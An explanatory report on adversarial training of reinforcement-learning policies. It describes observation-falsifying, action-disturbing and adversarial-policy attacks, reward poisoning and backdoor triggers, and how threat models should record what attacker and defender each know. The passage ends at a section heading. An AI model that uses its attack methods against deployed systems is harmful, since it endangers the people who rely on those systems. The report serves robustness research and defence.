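# Adversarial training of learned policies: what the defender may know about the attacker

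## Learned policies, attackers and adversarial training

Adversarial training is a method for making a machine-learning system harder to attack. The developer runs simulated attacks against the system during training and adjusts the system until the attacks do less damage. Researchers first used the method on image classifiers, which can mislabel a picture after changes too small for a person to notice, and later applied it to policies. A policy is a learned rule that maps what an agent observes to what it does. Examples include a robot's controller, a game-playing program, and a language model that operates a computer on someone's behalf.

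A policy acts repeatedly, and each action changes the situation it faces next. An attacker can therefore steer the policy toward a particular outcome over many steps, not just cause a single wrong answer. A developer who wants to simulate such an attacker has to decide which outcome it is aiming for.

### A delivery vehicle

A driverless delivery vehicle, for example, is in some state s at each step. The state covers its position and speed, the traffic around it and the parcels on board. The policy picks an action a, such as braking or turning left, and the world moves to a new state, partly by chance. Each step also earns a reward, a number the developer assigns to outcomes, such as 100 for a delivered parcel, minus 1,000 for a collision and minus 1 for every minute on the road. Reinforcement learning is the family of methods that search by trial and error, usually in a simulator, for the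 policy that collects the most reward.

Rewards that come later count for less. A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, multiplies the reward at step t by γ to the power t, so a parcel worth 100 that arrives ten steps from now counts as about 90 if γ is 0.99 and about 35 if γ is 0.9. Writing π(a|s) for the probability that policy π takes action a in state s, training looks for the π with the highest expected value of

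R(s₀, a₀) + γ R(s₁, a₁) + γ² R(s₂, a₂) + …

The vehicle acts on an observation assembled from cameras and satellite positioning, rather than on the state itself, and an attacker can exploit the difference between the two.

The victim is the policy under attack, and the defender is whoever trains it. The attacker is the real opponent, who appears after training, when the victim no longer changes. The training adversary is the attacker's stand-in, which the defender builds to train the victim against.

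### Ways to attack a finished policy

An attacker can falsify what the vehicle observes. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*, illustrate this with a car whose positioning system is slightly off. The error doesn't change the car's actual position, but the car plans its route from the wrong starting point and may hit a wall.

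An attacker can also leave the sensors alone and disturb the vehicle's actions or its surroundings. The survey *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Through Adversarial Attacks and Training* (Schott, Delas and colleagues, 2024) gives driving examples of both: the wheels receive a slightly different steering angle from the one the policy chose, or neighbouring cars change speed in the middle of a lane change. A false sensor reading does harm only if it changes the policy's decision, whereas a disturbance moves the vehicle itself, and everything afterwards starts from the new position.

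*Optimal Attack and Defense for Reinforcement Learning* (McMahan, Wu and colleagues, 2023) compares these attacks on a small problem. An agent has 20 steps to cross a ten-by-ten grid from one corner to the opposite one. It earns 1 for each step at the goal and loses 20 whenever it enters a cell of lava. Without an attack, the best policy earns 3. The attacker may interfere only in two unguarded areas near the edges of the grid, and it computes the most damaging attack of each type. Falsified observations lower the score to −100, because the agent walks into lava while its readings place it elsewhere. Altered actions lower it to −160. Moving the agent to another cell does the least damage, lowering the score only to 0, because an agent that finds itself in lava walks straight out again.

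The remaining way to attack a policy is to play against it as another agent. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Policies*, point out that pedestrians and other drivers can affect what a car's camera records only through physically possible actions, not by editing pixels. They tested whether that is enough for an attack in simulated contests between two humanoid robots. In one contest, a runner must get past a blocker to reach a finish line. An ordinary trained blocker won 47% of episodes. A blocker trained specifically against that runner, whose policy stayed fixed, won 86% by lying on the ground in contorted positions, without ever standing up. When the researchers replaced the runner's reading of its opponent's position with a constant, the runner won 99% of the time against the same blocker. The attack therefore worked through the runner's observations, although the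 attacker had no access to its sensors. Training the attacker took less than 3% of the steps used to train the victims.

*Neutral Agent-based Adversarial Policy Learning against Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) calls it highly impractical to assume that an attacker can overwrite observations directly, because the attacker would have to monitor and rewrite the victim's data stream throughout. That objection is fair if the attacker is a person breaking into a vehicle. It is weaker when the attack model represents a worst case for ordinary sensor error, which is how Zhang and colleagues motivate it. Some cases fall in between, such as the altered road signs that Schott and colleagues mention, where the attacker changes the scene rather than the camera's data. Falsified observations remain the common setting in research on attacked control policies, and most of the theory was developed for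 them.

### The perturbation set and the combined policy

If the attacker could substitute any observation, the victim's input would carry no information about the road. Zhang and colleagues therefore limit the attacker to a perturbation set, B(s), which contains the false observations it may present when the true state is s. If the vehicle is 100 metres from a junction, B(s) might contain every reading between 98 and 102 metres. A common choice is to let each number in the observation change by at most ε, independently of the others. Yamabe, Fukuchi and Sakuma (2024), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Behavior Manipulation*, set ε to 0.3 after standardising the observations, so each reading can be off by up to about a third of its normal spread.

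The size of the set reflects a judgement about the attacker. A tiny set gives the victim almost nothing to train against, but Schott and colleagues warn that with an enormous one, the policy has to cope equally well with every conceivable world and drifts towards choosing all actions with equal probability.

Now let the attacker follow a policy of its own, ν, where ν(ŝ|s) is the probability of presenting the false observation ŝ when the true state is s. The victim acts on ŝ. Anyone watching from the pavement observes only true states and actions, and what they observe is a single policy, the combined policy, which the literature writes π∘ν:

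(π∘ν)(a|s) = the sum, over all ŝ in B(s), of ν(ŝ|s) × π(a|ŝ)

Suppose the vehicle turns left with probability 0.9 when its reading is correct, and with probability 0.1 when the reading places it ten metres ahead of its true position. If an attacker presents the false reading three times out of four, the vehicle turns left with probability 0.25 × 0.9 + 0.75 × 0.1 = 0.3.

The formula also shows that the combined policy can only mix actions the victim already takes somewhere in B(s). If no reading in the set would make the vehicle turn right, no attack confined to the set can make it turn right at that point. The attacker's power therefore depends on both the size of the set and how much the victim's behaviour varies across neighbouring observations.

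To an attacker, a victim that no longer changes is part of the environment. The attacker takes in a state and outputs a false observation, and the victim's response helps determine the next state. McMahan and colleagues show that this is an ordinary reinforcement-learning problem, whether the attacker falsifies observations, disturbs actions or alters states. Gleave and colleagues make the same reduction for an attacker who acts as another agent. Standard algorithms will therefore find the attack, though how easily depends on how much of the victim the attacker can inspect. These algorithms also need a reward to maximise.

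### Training in two layers

Adversarial training puts this attacker inside the victim's own training. Schott and colleagues write it as one optimisation problem nested in another. With ν now standing for any kind of attack:

- outer layer: choose the victim π that earns the most reward while the attack ν* is running;
- inner layer: ν* is the attack that does best, against this particular π, on an objective Δ.

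The layers depend on each other. Every change to the victim changes which attack is best, so training procedures improve the victim and the attacker together or in turn. A learned training adversary therefore only approximates the true ν*.

Ordinary training cannot replace the outer layer. Zhang and colleagues construct a world with three states in which the best policy under honest observations earns nothing once an attacker can swap the observations. A policy that picks its actions at random still earns something there, because it ignores its observations. When McMahan and colleagues solved both layers for the grid experiment, the agent learned a path that passes between the two unguarded areas and still earned the full 3. The attacker can do nothing on that path, so the result would hold whatever the attacker wanted.

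In most problems, the victim cannot avoid interference entirely, just as a delivery vehicle cannot avoid every street where someone might interfere with it, so the choice of Δ matters. Schott and colleagues leave Δ open in the general formula because researchers have defined it in different ways. The training adversary may try to make the victim's actions differ as much as possible from its normal ones, or to make them match a chosen target. It may try to lower the victim's reward over the whole trip. It may also collect a reward designed for it, such as one for making the vehicle crash. Each choice produces a different adversary, so the victim trained against it learns a different policy.

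The inner layer needs an objective to maximise. Without one, it cannot rank attacks, and the outer layer has nothing to defend against. The defender has to choose this objective before the real attacker appears. Methods for training robust policies differ mainly in which objective they use and in what justifies the defender's choice.

### Zero-sum and general-sum objectives

The easiest thing to write is the victim's own reward with a minus sign. The problem is then zero-sum: whatever the victim loses the attacker gains, and one reward function describes both sides. The defender needs no information about the attacker's wishes, having written the victim's reward already. The choice also buys a real guarantee. If the vehicle keeps a reward of at least 60 against the attack that lowers its reward most, it keeps at least 60 against every attacker with the same powers, whatever that attacker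 is after. (In practice the figure is only as good as the search for the worst attack.)

The guarantee covers only the victim's reward. In a general-sum problem, the attacker and victim have separate reward functions, which may conflict in some places and agree in others. McMahan and colleagues give the attacker its own reward function, g. Setting g to minus the victim's reward recovers the zero-sum case, while a g that equals 1 whenever the victim's action matches a chosen policy describes an attacker who wants the victim to behave in a particular way. In a driving example from Yamabe and colleagues, an attacker who wants to minimise the vehicle's reward will try to cause an accident. Another might make the vehicle slow down at a certain crossing to create congestion, or bring it past a particular shop that profits from the visit.

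As a rough illustration, an undisturbed trip might earn the vehicle a reward of 90, a trip with a collision −900, and a detour past the shop 85. A zero-sum training adversary concentrates on causing collisions, and the victim learns to withstand such attacks. The shopkeeper's attack lowers the vehicle's reward by only 5, yet it fully achieves the shopkeeper's goal.

McMahan and colleagues treat the general case as a Stackelberg game, in which the defender first commits to a policy and the attacker then replies with the attack that maximises its own reward, g. If several attacks are equally good for the attacker, the defender assumes it will choose the one that hurts the victim most. The defender has to know g to work out the reply. In the zero-sum case g is simply the negative of the victim's reward, which largely explains why so much work starts there.

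Physical realism does not determine which case applies. Gleave and colleagues' framework gives each player a separate reward, but they ran their experiments on zero-sum games, reasoning that in a collaborative activity such as driving, even the best possible policy may be exploitable. For example, a vehicle that always brakes for people on the road is behaving correctly, but anyone can stop it by stepping into the road.

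### Attacks on the training itself

All of these attackers target a policy that has already been trained. Poisoning attackers instead interfere with the training. *Defense Against Reward Poisoning Attacks in Reinforcement Learning* (Banihashem, Singla and Radanovic, 2021) studies an attacker who changes the rewards during training so that the agent learns a policy the attacker has chosen. *Adversarial Inception Backdoor Attacks against Reinforcement Learning* (Rathbun, Oprea and Amato, 2025) studies backdoors, where the agent learns its intended task and performs it normally, but a fixed trigger in its observations after deployment sets off behaviour that the attacker planted during training.

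The line between attacks on training and attacks during operation can be hard to see, since a backdoor's trigger arrives through the sensors much as a falsified reading does. The difference is that an attacker who plants a backdoor creates the weakness during training, whereas one who falsifies readings must exploit weaknesses that honest training left behind. Tampering with rewards is also hard to classify. McMahan and colleagues count tampering with the victim's reward among the attacks possible during operation, while Schott and colleagues set it aside because only training uses the reward. The second view is the practical one for a policy that has stopped learning, because changing the reward for a delivery does not change where the vehicle drives.

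Adversarial training also exposes a policy to attacks while it learns, but the defender runs these attacks and can stop them. It depends on the defender's simulator, rewards and training code being sound. If an attacker has already corrupted those, a better training adversary won't help, and the defender has to protect the training process itself.

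## Writing the threat model: what each side knows, and when

The usual taxonomy in adversarial machine learning, which *SHERLOC* (2026) follows, defines an attacker by what it knows about its target, what it can do and what it wants. A threat model for a robust policy has to describe the defender as well, because the defender can build anything it knows about the real attacker into the training adversary. It also has to specify when each side knows something, since the defender does most of its work before the attacker appears.

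### The knowledge table

Most of what matters in a threat model fits in a table with seven rows and four columns. The moment of release, after which the victim no longer changes, needs to be fixed first. For each row, the four columns then list what the attacker has from the training period, what it can get after release, and what the defender has at the same two times. If nobody knows what belongs in a cell, it should be marked "unknown", because readers cannot tell whether a blank cell was left empty on purpose or forgotten.

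In the invented example below, the attacker is a shopkeeper who wants delivery vehicles to drive past the shop, and the defender is the company that trains the vehicles' policy.

| | Attacker, during training | Attacker, after release | Defender, during training | Defender, after release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Victim's weights | none | none | all | all |
| Victim's outputs | none | the turns a vehicle takes | the network's output on any input | the same, plus trip logs |
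| Victim's reward | unknown | a guess: quick, safe delivery | the exact function | the exact function |
| Attacker's objective | not yet chosen | trips past the shop | unknown | unknown, unless the logs reveal it |
| Perturbation set | no access yet | position readings up to 2 metres off | assumes up to 3 metres | the same assumption |
| Number of attackers | none yet | one | assumes one | unknown |
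| Query budget | none | 500 trips | assumes at most 1,000 trips | the same assumption |

The defender knows everything in the top three rows, and the attacker has to find it out. The defender, in turn, has to find out the attacker's objective. The last three rows are limits on the attacker's power. The attacker's cell gives the real limit, and the defender's cell gives the limit the defender planned for, which may be different. This company allowed for more than the shopkeeper can do, but if the readings were 5 metres off, its test results would no longer apply. *Robust In-Context Reinforcement Learning Under Reward Poisoning Attacks* (2025) varies the real and planned limits separately for an attacker who corrupts rewards. Agents trained against an attack budget of 1 kept some of their robustness against budgets of 3 and 5.

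The defender's last column can gain entries over time. In *SHERLOC*, repeated attacks on different inputs give the defender evidence about who is attacking. The company might notice in its logs that all the disturbed trips pass the same shop. By then the policy is already on the road, so the company can use the discovery only to improve the next version.

### Four levels of access

The rows for weights and outputs are usually summed up in one label, such as "black-box". What matters is what the attacker can compute.

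An attacker with white-box access has the victim's internals, so it can compute whatever the victim computes, including the activations (the intermediate values inside the network). It can also compute gradients, which measure how strongly each number in the observation pushes an action's probability up or down. A gradient attack repeatedly moves every number a small step in the direction that helps the attacker, bringing the result back into the perturbation set if it has left it. *ARB4WM* (2026), a robustness benchmark for control policies, uses such attacks. An attacker that plays against the victim can use the internals differently. In *Red Teaming with Mind Reading* (Casper, Killian and colleagues, 2022), it reads the victim's action probabilities, activations and estimate of future reward at every step.

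With grey-box access, the attacker can run the victim's network on any input and read the output, but it cannot see the weights. It can test every candidate observation in private and present only the best one to the victim. It can also approximate a gradient by changing one number at a time, which takes 21 evaluations for an observation of 20 numbers and 100,001 for an image of 100,000 numbers. A white-box attacker needs only one backward pass through the network. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2023) assumes grey-box access to a Go program, so its attacker can check how the program would reply while planning its own moves.

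A black-box attacker sees only the inputs and actions that occur. To find out what the vehicle would do if its position reading were ten metres off, the attacker has to present that reading on the road, and each trial shows it one action rather than a probability. If the vehicle turns left with probability 0.3, an estimate from 100 trials will typically be off by about 0.05. The attacker can learn by trial and error, or train a substitute network to imitate the victim and attack the substitute, as in *Advantage-based Temporal Attack in Reinforcement Learning* (2026).

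A no-box attacker sees the inputs but not the actions, and has to infer each action from what happens next. This can be enough for an effective attack. Yamabe and colleagues attacked a simulated robot arm that had learned to open a window, to make it close the window instead. A policy trained to close windows scores 4,543 on that task. The victim scored 3,962 under their black-box attack and 4,036 under their no-box attack. They attribute the small difference to the simulator's deterministic physics, which makes the next state predictable without seeing the action. More access allows a better attack but does not guarantee one. Under a white-box attack that optimised each false observation separately, without planning ahead, the victim scored only 1,666.

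The labels also change meaning from paper to paper. In *Reinforcement Learning Inspired Black-box Adversarial Attacks for Computer Vision* (2026) and *Divided We Fall* (2025), a black-box attacker chooses inputs and reads the outputs, which is grey-box access in this report's terms. In *Constrained Black-Box Attacks Against Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025), the attacker never sees the agents' actions. In the stricter of two versions, it also cannot read the observations it alters, which is less than no-box access.

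The query budget also needs a definition of what counts as a query. For attackers who copy a model by training on its answers, *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* (2026) counts total calls and distinct prompts, and leaves the attacker's own computing out of the budget. For a vehicle, a query might be one decision or one whole trip, and the two counts differ by a factor of hundreds. The budget can also be zero. In *Demonstration-Guided Observation Attacks on Black-Box Safe Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Robotic Systems* (2026), the attacker prepares with recordings of the task, tests candidate perturbations on its own models, and makes no queries beyond the victim's normal operation.

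### Two published threat models

In the humanoid contests described earlier, Gleave and colleagues give the attacker unlimited black-box access. It can play against the victim any number of times and see the actions the victim samples, but not its weights or activations. They keep the victim frozen and defend this as realistic because developers of safety-critical systems normally validate a model and then stop changing it, so that retraining cannot introduce new faults.

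Freezing turns the two-player game into the ordinary reinforcement-learning problem of the previous section. In the game, the next state s′ depends on the current state s, the attacker's action a and the victim's action b, with probability T(s′|s, a, b). The victim draws b from its policy π(b|s). Since π never changes, the attacker can average over the victim's actions:

probability of s′ given s and a = the sum, over all b, of π(b|s) × T(s′|s, a, b)

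Only the attacker's action remains on the left. Suppose a runner dodges left with probability 0.8, and a blocker who moves left stops the runner 90% of the time when the runner dodges left and 10% of the time otherwise. Moving left then succeeds with probability 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74, and this stays the same as long as the runner's policy is fixed. If the runner kept learning and began dodging left only 20% of the time, the same move in the same state would succeed with probability 0.26, and the blocker's earlier experience would mislead it.

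The attacker may know the physics, T, but it does not know the victim's policy, π, so it cannot calculate the sum and has to learn by playing. Some victims' networks have memory, and for them the formula holds only if the state includes the memory's contents.

"Unlimited" access is a large assumption. The attackers trained for 20 million steps, which took about eight hours on four processor cores in a simulator. A real vehicle making one decision per second would need 231 days of nonstop driving to complete as many steps. Anyone who can collect that much experience probably has a copy of the victim to run, and Wang and colleagues point out that running a copy naturally gives grey-box access. Such an attacker may therefore be able to do more than the black-box assumption allows.

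Zheng, Ma and colleagues (2023), in *Toward Evaluating Robustness of Reinforcement Learning with Adversarial Policy*, assume the attacker knows less. It does not know the victim's weights, activations, architecture or training settings. They also withhold the training reward and the value function, which is the victim's learned estimate of future reward, because these are used only in training. Only the policy network is deployed, so an attacker who encounters the victim afterwards cannot read them. They criticise an earlier attack method, SA-RL, for relying on the training rewards.

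This attack still needs an objective to minimise, so Zheng and colleagues use an indicator that equals 1 if the victim completes its task, for example by running far enough or winning the game, and 0 otherwise. Their argument is stronger for the value function than for the reward, because an outsider cannot easily reconstruct a trained network but can often guess roughly what a policy is meant to achieve. The indicator is such a guess. Withholding the exact reward did little to protect the victims. The attack lowered the performance of agents trained with WocaR, a method for making policies robust, by 34% to 54% on four control tasks.

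The next table compares the two threat models. It omits the column for the attacker during training, because neither attacker has anything from that period, and the column for the defender after release, because both threat models specify only that the victim stays fixed.

| | Gleave and colleagues: attacker, after release | Zheng and colleagues: attacker, after release | Both: defender, during training |
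|---|---|---|---|
| Victim's weights | none | none | not stated, but necessarily available |
| Victim's outputs | sampled actions | their effect on the state | not stated, but necessarily available |
| Victim's reward | who wins the game | whether the victim succeeds | not stated, but necessarily available |
| Attacker's objective | to win | to make the victim fail | not stated |
| Perturbation set | none: it acts only through its own body | observations within ε, or an opponent's moves | not stated |
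| Number of attackers | one | one | not stated |
| Query budget | unlimited | not stated | not stated |

### What an empty defender's column hides

Both of these are attack papers, and a claim that an attack works doesn't depend on what the defender knew. The same is true of the 2025 and 2026 attack papers mentioned above, which describe the attacker in detail. *Constrained Black-Box Attacks* even specifies that the attacker knows the number of agents and the numerical bounds of their observations.

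A claim that a defence works depends on what the defender knows about the attacker, yet the threat models in recent defence papers often describe only the attacker. Yamabe and colleagues, for example, propose both an attack and a defence, but their threat model covers only the attacker's objective, its access and its power over observations. They state elsewhere in the paper that the defender does not know the target behaviour.

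*Off-Policy Actor-Critic for Adversarial Observation Robustness* (Nakanishi, Kubo and colleagues, 2025) sets the attacker's objective to the negative of the victim's reward and limits its perturbations to a single ε, with test values taken from earlier studies. Readers have to infer from the algorithm that the defender trains with the correct objective and ε. On a simulated running robot, the reward of an undefended policy fell from 10,985 to −51 under the worst attack, while one version of the method still earned 4,647. This is a large gain for a defender who knows the size of the attack, but the 4,647 result doesn't show how well the method works when the defender guesses the size wrong.

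*Robust Multi-Agent Path Finding under Observation Attacks* (Ahmed, 2026) uses more knowledge of the test. Four robots share one policy and must reach their goals on a small grid while an attacker alters what they observe. The threat model specifies the perturbation set and the attacker's objective, which is to make each robot abandon its normal action, but it does not specify what the defender knows. During training, Ahmed repeatedly scores the policy under two gradient attacks, each at sizes 0.10 and 0.20, and keeps the version with the best score. The final test has 21 settings. Ten use the same two attacks at five sizes each, and the other eleven use random sensor faults.

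The success rate in the worst setting rose from 2.5% to 59.2%, and to 77.5% with an extra smoothing step. The test maps were new, so the policy had not memorised them, but every gradient attack in the test was of a type already used to choose the policy. The figures are therefore good evidence of how the policy performs when the defender knows which methods the attacker will use. Ahmed warns that stronger attacks may lower them. If the threat model had included the entry "defender knows the attack methods", readers could have seen this limit on the evidence without reconstructing the selection procedure.

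The same thing can happen without any intent to mislead. One team usually writes both the training code and the test. The training adversary can't run without an objective, an ε and an attack algorithm, and it is convenient to copy these from the test. If the delivery company trained against the shopkeeper's objective and then tested with the shopkeeper's attack, it would report an accurate and very low attack reward. To get that result outside the experiment, the company would have to know the shopkeeper's plan before the shopkeeper made it. In some settings the defender does have such knowledge. An opponent at Go wants to win, and developers of language-model agents may write the simulated attacker's goals themselves. Whoever fills in the table has to state which case applies.

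A paper can fill in the column in a few sentences. *Pessimistic-Behavior / Greedy-Target Q-Learning against Adversarial State Perturbations* (Venkatesh, Sun and Zheng, 2026) states that the real attacker appears only at test time, that the learning agent knows ε or an upper bound on it, and that its updates may use the true state, whereas the deployed agent sees only the altered observation. The entries after release mattered in the experiments because most of the protection came from a rule the agent applies while it is running. The agent considers every true state that fits the observations so far and picks the action whose worst outcome is least bad. That rule needs ε after release as well as during training. In all three test problems it also needs a model of the environment's dynamics, which would require an eighth row in the table.

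Neighbouring fields also describe the defender. *Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling* (2026) has a paragraph on the defender's capability. The defender controls the training process but does not know what the backdoor is, or whether the data contain one. *Game-Theoretic Modeling of Stealthy Intrusion Defense against MDP-Based Attackers* (2026) analyses a defender who does not know where in the network the intruder is. It compares intruders who see the defender's move, hold only a belief about it, or know nothing.

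### Kerckhoffs's principle

Security engineers fill in the attacker's columns using an old rule from Auguste Kerckhoffs, a nineteenth-century Dutch cryptographer, who held that a cipher should remain secure even if everything about it except the key is public. Claude Shannon later put it as "the enemy knows the system". For a learned policy, this means assuming that the attacker knows the training method, the perturbation set and the training adversary's objective. Under a strict reading, the attacker also knows the weights, since a policy has nothing like a key that the defender can keep secret and easily replace.

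Some threat models do not follow the rule. *Mitigating Backdoors* also considers attackers who know the defence exists, but *Divided We Fall* defines black-box attackers as unaware of any defence. *FOE-Dreamer* (2026), which trains a policy to defend computer networks, models two scripted intruders, one cautious and one bold, and explicitly rules out attackers who retrain against the deployed defender. Results under such assumptions may not hold once the method is published.

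Kerckhoffs's principle does not cover the defender's columns. The delivery company could follow it fully, publishing its weights and testing against attackers who have studied them, and still have trained against the shopkeeper's exact objective. The test would show that inspecting the policy does not help the shopkeeper, but it would show little about a rival who wants the vehicle to stop at a different address. A cautious threat model assumes that the attacker knows a great deal and the defender very little, and the principle supplies only the first assumption.

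Following the principle even makes a wrong guess about the attacker's objective more harmful. If the attacker knows that the training adversary tried to cause collisions, it also knows that the victim wasn't trained against attempts to cause detours.

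## The argument that defenders do not know the attacker's objective

If the delivery company does not know what the shopkeeper wants, it cannot build a training adversary with the same objective. Yamabe and colleagues argue that defenders generally lack this knowledge when the attack is behaviour-targeted, meaning that the attacker steers the victim towards a behaviour the attacker has chosen.

### The ideal training objective

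Let J(π) be the discounted reward the victim expects to collect on its own task. Let R_tgt(s, a) be the attacker's reward function, which is highest when the victim behaves exactly as the attacker specified, and let G(π) be the expected discounted total of R_tgt. The fully informed defender looks for the policy π that makes this quantity as small as possible:

J_def(π) = −J(π) + λ × [ max over ν of G(π∘ν) − G(π) ]

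The first term is the negative of the victim's own reward, so a policy that performs its task well scores low. The term in brackets is how much more reward the attacker collects under the best attack ν than it would without attacking. The weight λ sets how much ordinary performance the defender will give up to reduce that gain.

Suppose R_tgt is 1 for each trip past the shop, λ is 50, and there is no discounting. One policy earns 90 when nobody interferes and passes the shop on 10% of trips. The best attack raises that share to 70%, so the policy's score is −90 + 50 × (0.7 − 0.1) = −60. A more cautious policy earns 84, and the best attack raises its share from 10% to only 20%, so its score is −84 + 50 × (0.2 − 0.1) = −79. The defender should prefer the more cautious policy because its score is lower.

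Oddly, the formula favors a vehicle that drives past the shop on every trip. If that vehicle earns 85, it scores −85 and beats both, because an attack can no longer add anything. This is acceptable if the company objects only to outsiders choosing its routes, but not if it objects to the detour itself.

Ordinary robust training is a special case. If the attacker wants only to lower the victim's reward, then R_tgt = −R and G = −J, and the brackets become J(π) minus the lowest J(π∘ν) that any attack can cause. Collecting terms gives

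J_def(π) = −(1 − λ) × J(π) − λ × (min over ν of J(π∘ν))

When λ is 0, the defender maximises clean reward. When λ is 1, it maximises reward under the worst attack, which is the two-layer problem described earlier. Values in between mix the two, and above 1 the formula would count clean reward against the victim. Every quantity here comes from R, which the defender wrote.

### From an independent goal to an unknown one

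For other choices of R_tgt, the argument runs in four steps:

1. The attacker chooses the target behaviour for its own reasons, independently of the victim's reward.
2. The defender therefore cannot work out R_tgt from R.
3. The defender has no other access to the behaviour the attacker intends.
4. Without R_tgt, the defender cannot compute the gradients it needs to minimise J_def.

The car that an attacker steers past a particular shop illustrates the first two steps. R contains the value of a delivery and the penalty for a collision, so a defender cannot learn the shop's address by studying it. Yamabe and colleagues also describe a recommender system that reads a user's purchase history and earns reward when the user is satisfied. An attacker who only wanted to lower that reward would make the recommendations worse. A seller might instead want the system to promote one product, or to stop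 suggesting a rival's, and users might end up nearly as satisfied as before. The defender cannot tell from the satisfaction score which product the seller is targeting.

The fourth step is sound, even for methods that never use a formula for the reward. Reinforcement learning can estimate a gradient from simulated trips, but only if each trip has a score. A company without R_tgt can simulate a million trips without knowing how the shopkeeper would score any of them, so it cannot search for the best attack or tell whether a change to the victim has made that attack less profitable.

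The argument depends most on its third step, which is also the least supported. An objective can be independent of the victim's reward and still be known to the defender, who may have learned it from the rules of a game, a list of likely harms or an earlier attack. Yamabe and colleagues assume that no such source exists. On that assumption, they set aside adversarial training and two families of defence that measure robustness by the victim's reward. Certified defences guarantee a minimum reward under attack, and regret-based defences minimise the gap between attacked and unattacked reward. Their own method relies on a bound on the attacker's extra gain that holds for any R_tgt.

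### An unknown number of attackers

*Neutral Agent-based Adversarial Policy Learning against Deep Reinforcement Learning* makes a parallel argument about the number of attackers. In its battles from the computer game StarCraft II, the victims command one army and the game's own program commands the other. The attackers are a few neutral units that move around the map without fighting. These units move at random during the victims' training. The researchers then freeze the victims and train the neutral units to make the victims lose. On a map with eight soldiers a side, the victims' win rate fell from 95% to 8%. In a motorway simulation with three attacking cars, the victims' success rate fell from 100% to 12%.

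The researchers call the attack very difficult to defend against, partly because the number of attackers can vary. To test this they first gave the defender the missing knowledge. They fixed the policy of three attackers and retrained the victims against them:

| Victims' win rate | Before retraining | After retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Under attack | 0% | 80% |
| Without attack | 95% | 35% |

(The text and the table name different maps for this experiment.) The victims learned to beat these three attackers but forgot much of their ordinary task. The defence failed, as the researchers say, but we can learn little from this about missing knowledge, because the defender knew both the number of attackers and their exact policy. The retraining did not converge, and the researchers do not mention including any unattacked games, so the procedure may have caused the loss of ordinary skill.

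Their second experiment, which is more relevant to the argument, tested PATROL, a defence for two-player games that trains the victim against an adversary and tries to balance resisting attack with doing the ordinary task. On a map with one soldier on each side, victims trained with PATROL won 82% of games under attack and 98% without an attack. The researchers object that PATROL assumes a zero-sum contest with a single attacker whose agent the defender knows in advance, which they call untenable in practice. When they changed the number of attackers and retrained them, the victims' win rate under attack fell to 38%.

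That drop combines the effect of changing the number of attackers with the effect of retraining them. Newly trained attackers usually do better against a finished victim than the ones it trained against, even when their number stays the same. The paper reports no run with the original number of newly trained attackers, so its figures don't show how much of the drop came from the defender assuming the wrong number. The criticism of the assumption still stands, because a defence that needs the attacker's agent in advance is useless to a defender who cannot get it.

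Not knowing the number of attackers is also easier to handle than not knowing their objective. A defender who plans for up to five attackers is prepared for three, provided the other two can be inactive without affecting anything. The same goes for the perturbation set. Yamabe and colleagues accept that the defender does not know the attacker's true set, and train within a region the defender chooses. Overestimating lowers ordinary performance somewhat but is safer than underestimating. Objectives have no such order, because training against an attacker who wants collisions does not prepare the defender for one who wants detours, and no larger objective includes both in the way that five attackers include three.

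### Opponents whose goal follows from the rules

The third step is false in some settings. The rules of Go and of the humanoid contests make one side's win the other side's loss, so R_tgt = −R is true of the opponent, and the defender may use it.

Much of the literature on robust control uses the same equation without that backing. *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning with Risk Sensitivity and Critic Consistency Regularization* (2026) is typical in defining the adversary's reward as the negative of the victim's. This definition gives the training adversary an objective, but it is not evidence about which attackers the policy will face after release.

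Zero-sum training can still protect against attackers with other goals, if achieving those goals greatly reduces the victim's reward. In slides for the ICLR 2026 conference, Yamabe and colleagues add the example of an attacker who wants a crash at a chosen place and time. Suppose, as before, that an undisturbed trip earns 90 and a trip with a collision −900, and that zero-sum training guarantees an average of at least 60. If no trip earns more than 90, collisions can happen on at most about 3% of trips, since 90 − 990 × 0.03 is roughly 60. That limit applies whether the attacker wants one particular car hit or any crash. Under the same guarantee, the shopkeeper can divert every trip, because a detour still earns 85. The argument from independence therefore applies fully only to goals that reduce the victim's reward slightly or not at all.

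### Naming harms instead of motives

A defender may know which outcomes it wants to prevent even if it cannot guess what attackers want. In *Neutral Agent-based Adversarial Policy Learning against Deep Reinforcement Learning*, the attackers cannot see the victims' reward, so the researchers build a substitute from "failure paths", or ways in which the task can go wrong. The two general ones are damage to the victims and delay to their task. For driving, the examples are a collision, a late arrival and driving against the traffic. The researchers set the weight of each by hand. A defender such as the company that built the vehicle can write a better list than these outsiders.

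In safe reinforcement learning, the defender writes a cost function that records violations of a safety rule, and trains the policy to maximise reward while keeping the expected cost below a threshold. In *On the Robustness of Safe Reinforcement Learning under Observational Perturbations*, Liu, Guo and colleagues (2022) train policies against an adversary that falsifies observations to maximise this cost. Because the adversary's objective is the defender's own cost function, the defender does not need to know who might want a violation or why.

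In this setting the defender can even know more than the attacker. In *Demonstration-Guided Observation Attacks on Black-Box Safe Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Robotic Systems*, the attacker wants to cause safety violations but has never seen the safety rule, so it estimates one from 20 recorded episodes of safe behaviour. It does this by learning a score that separates the recorded states from those its own learning agent visits. The same study also suggests that knowing the objective does not ensure a good defence. The adversarial training it tested gave inconsistent protection, while smoothing the policy did reduce the violations.

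Yamabe and colleagues' main experiments support this reply more than their argument does. In these experiments, the attacker wants the victim to do the opposite of the task it learned, as with the window-opening robot arm mentioned earlier. Yamabe and colleagues correctly point out that the reward for closing is not simply the negative of the reward for opening, so a zero-sum adversary would be pursuing a different objective. The defences in their comparison were not given the attacker's objective, but a human defender could have guessed it, since closing the window is probably the first unwelcome behaviour anyone would name for a window-opening robot.

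The shopkeeper's objective is harder to guess. Vehicles drive past shops all day without harm, and a city has thousands of addresses that someone might pay to have traffic sent to. The recommender has the same problem, because each product it suggests is one that some users want. The defender can widen the list until it includes "the vehicle does something it would not have done with correct readings", which covers every case. But that entry does not describe a goal, so a defender who trains on it is no longer assuming an objective.

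### When the reward leaves something out

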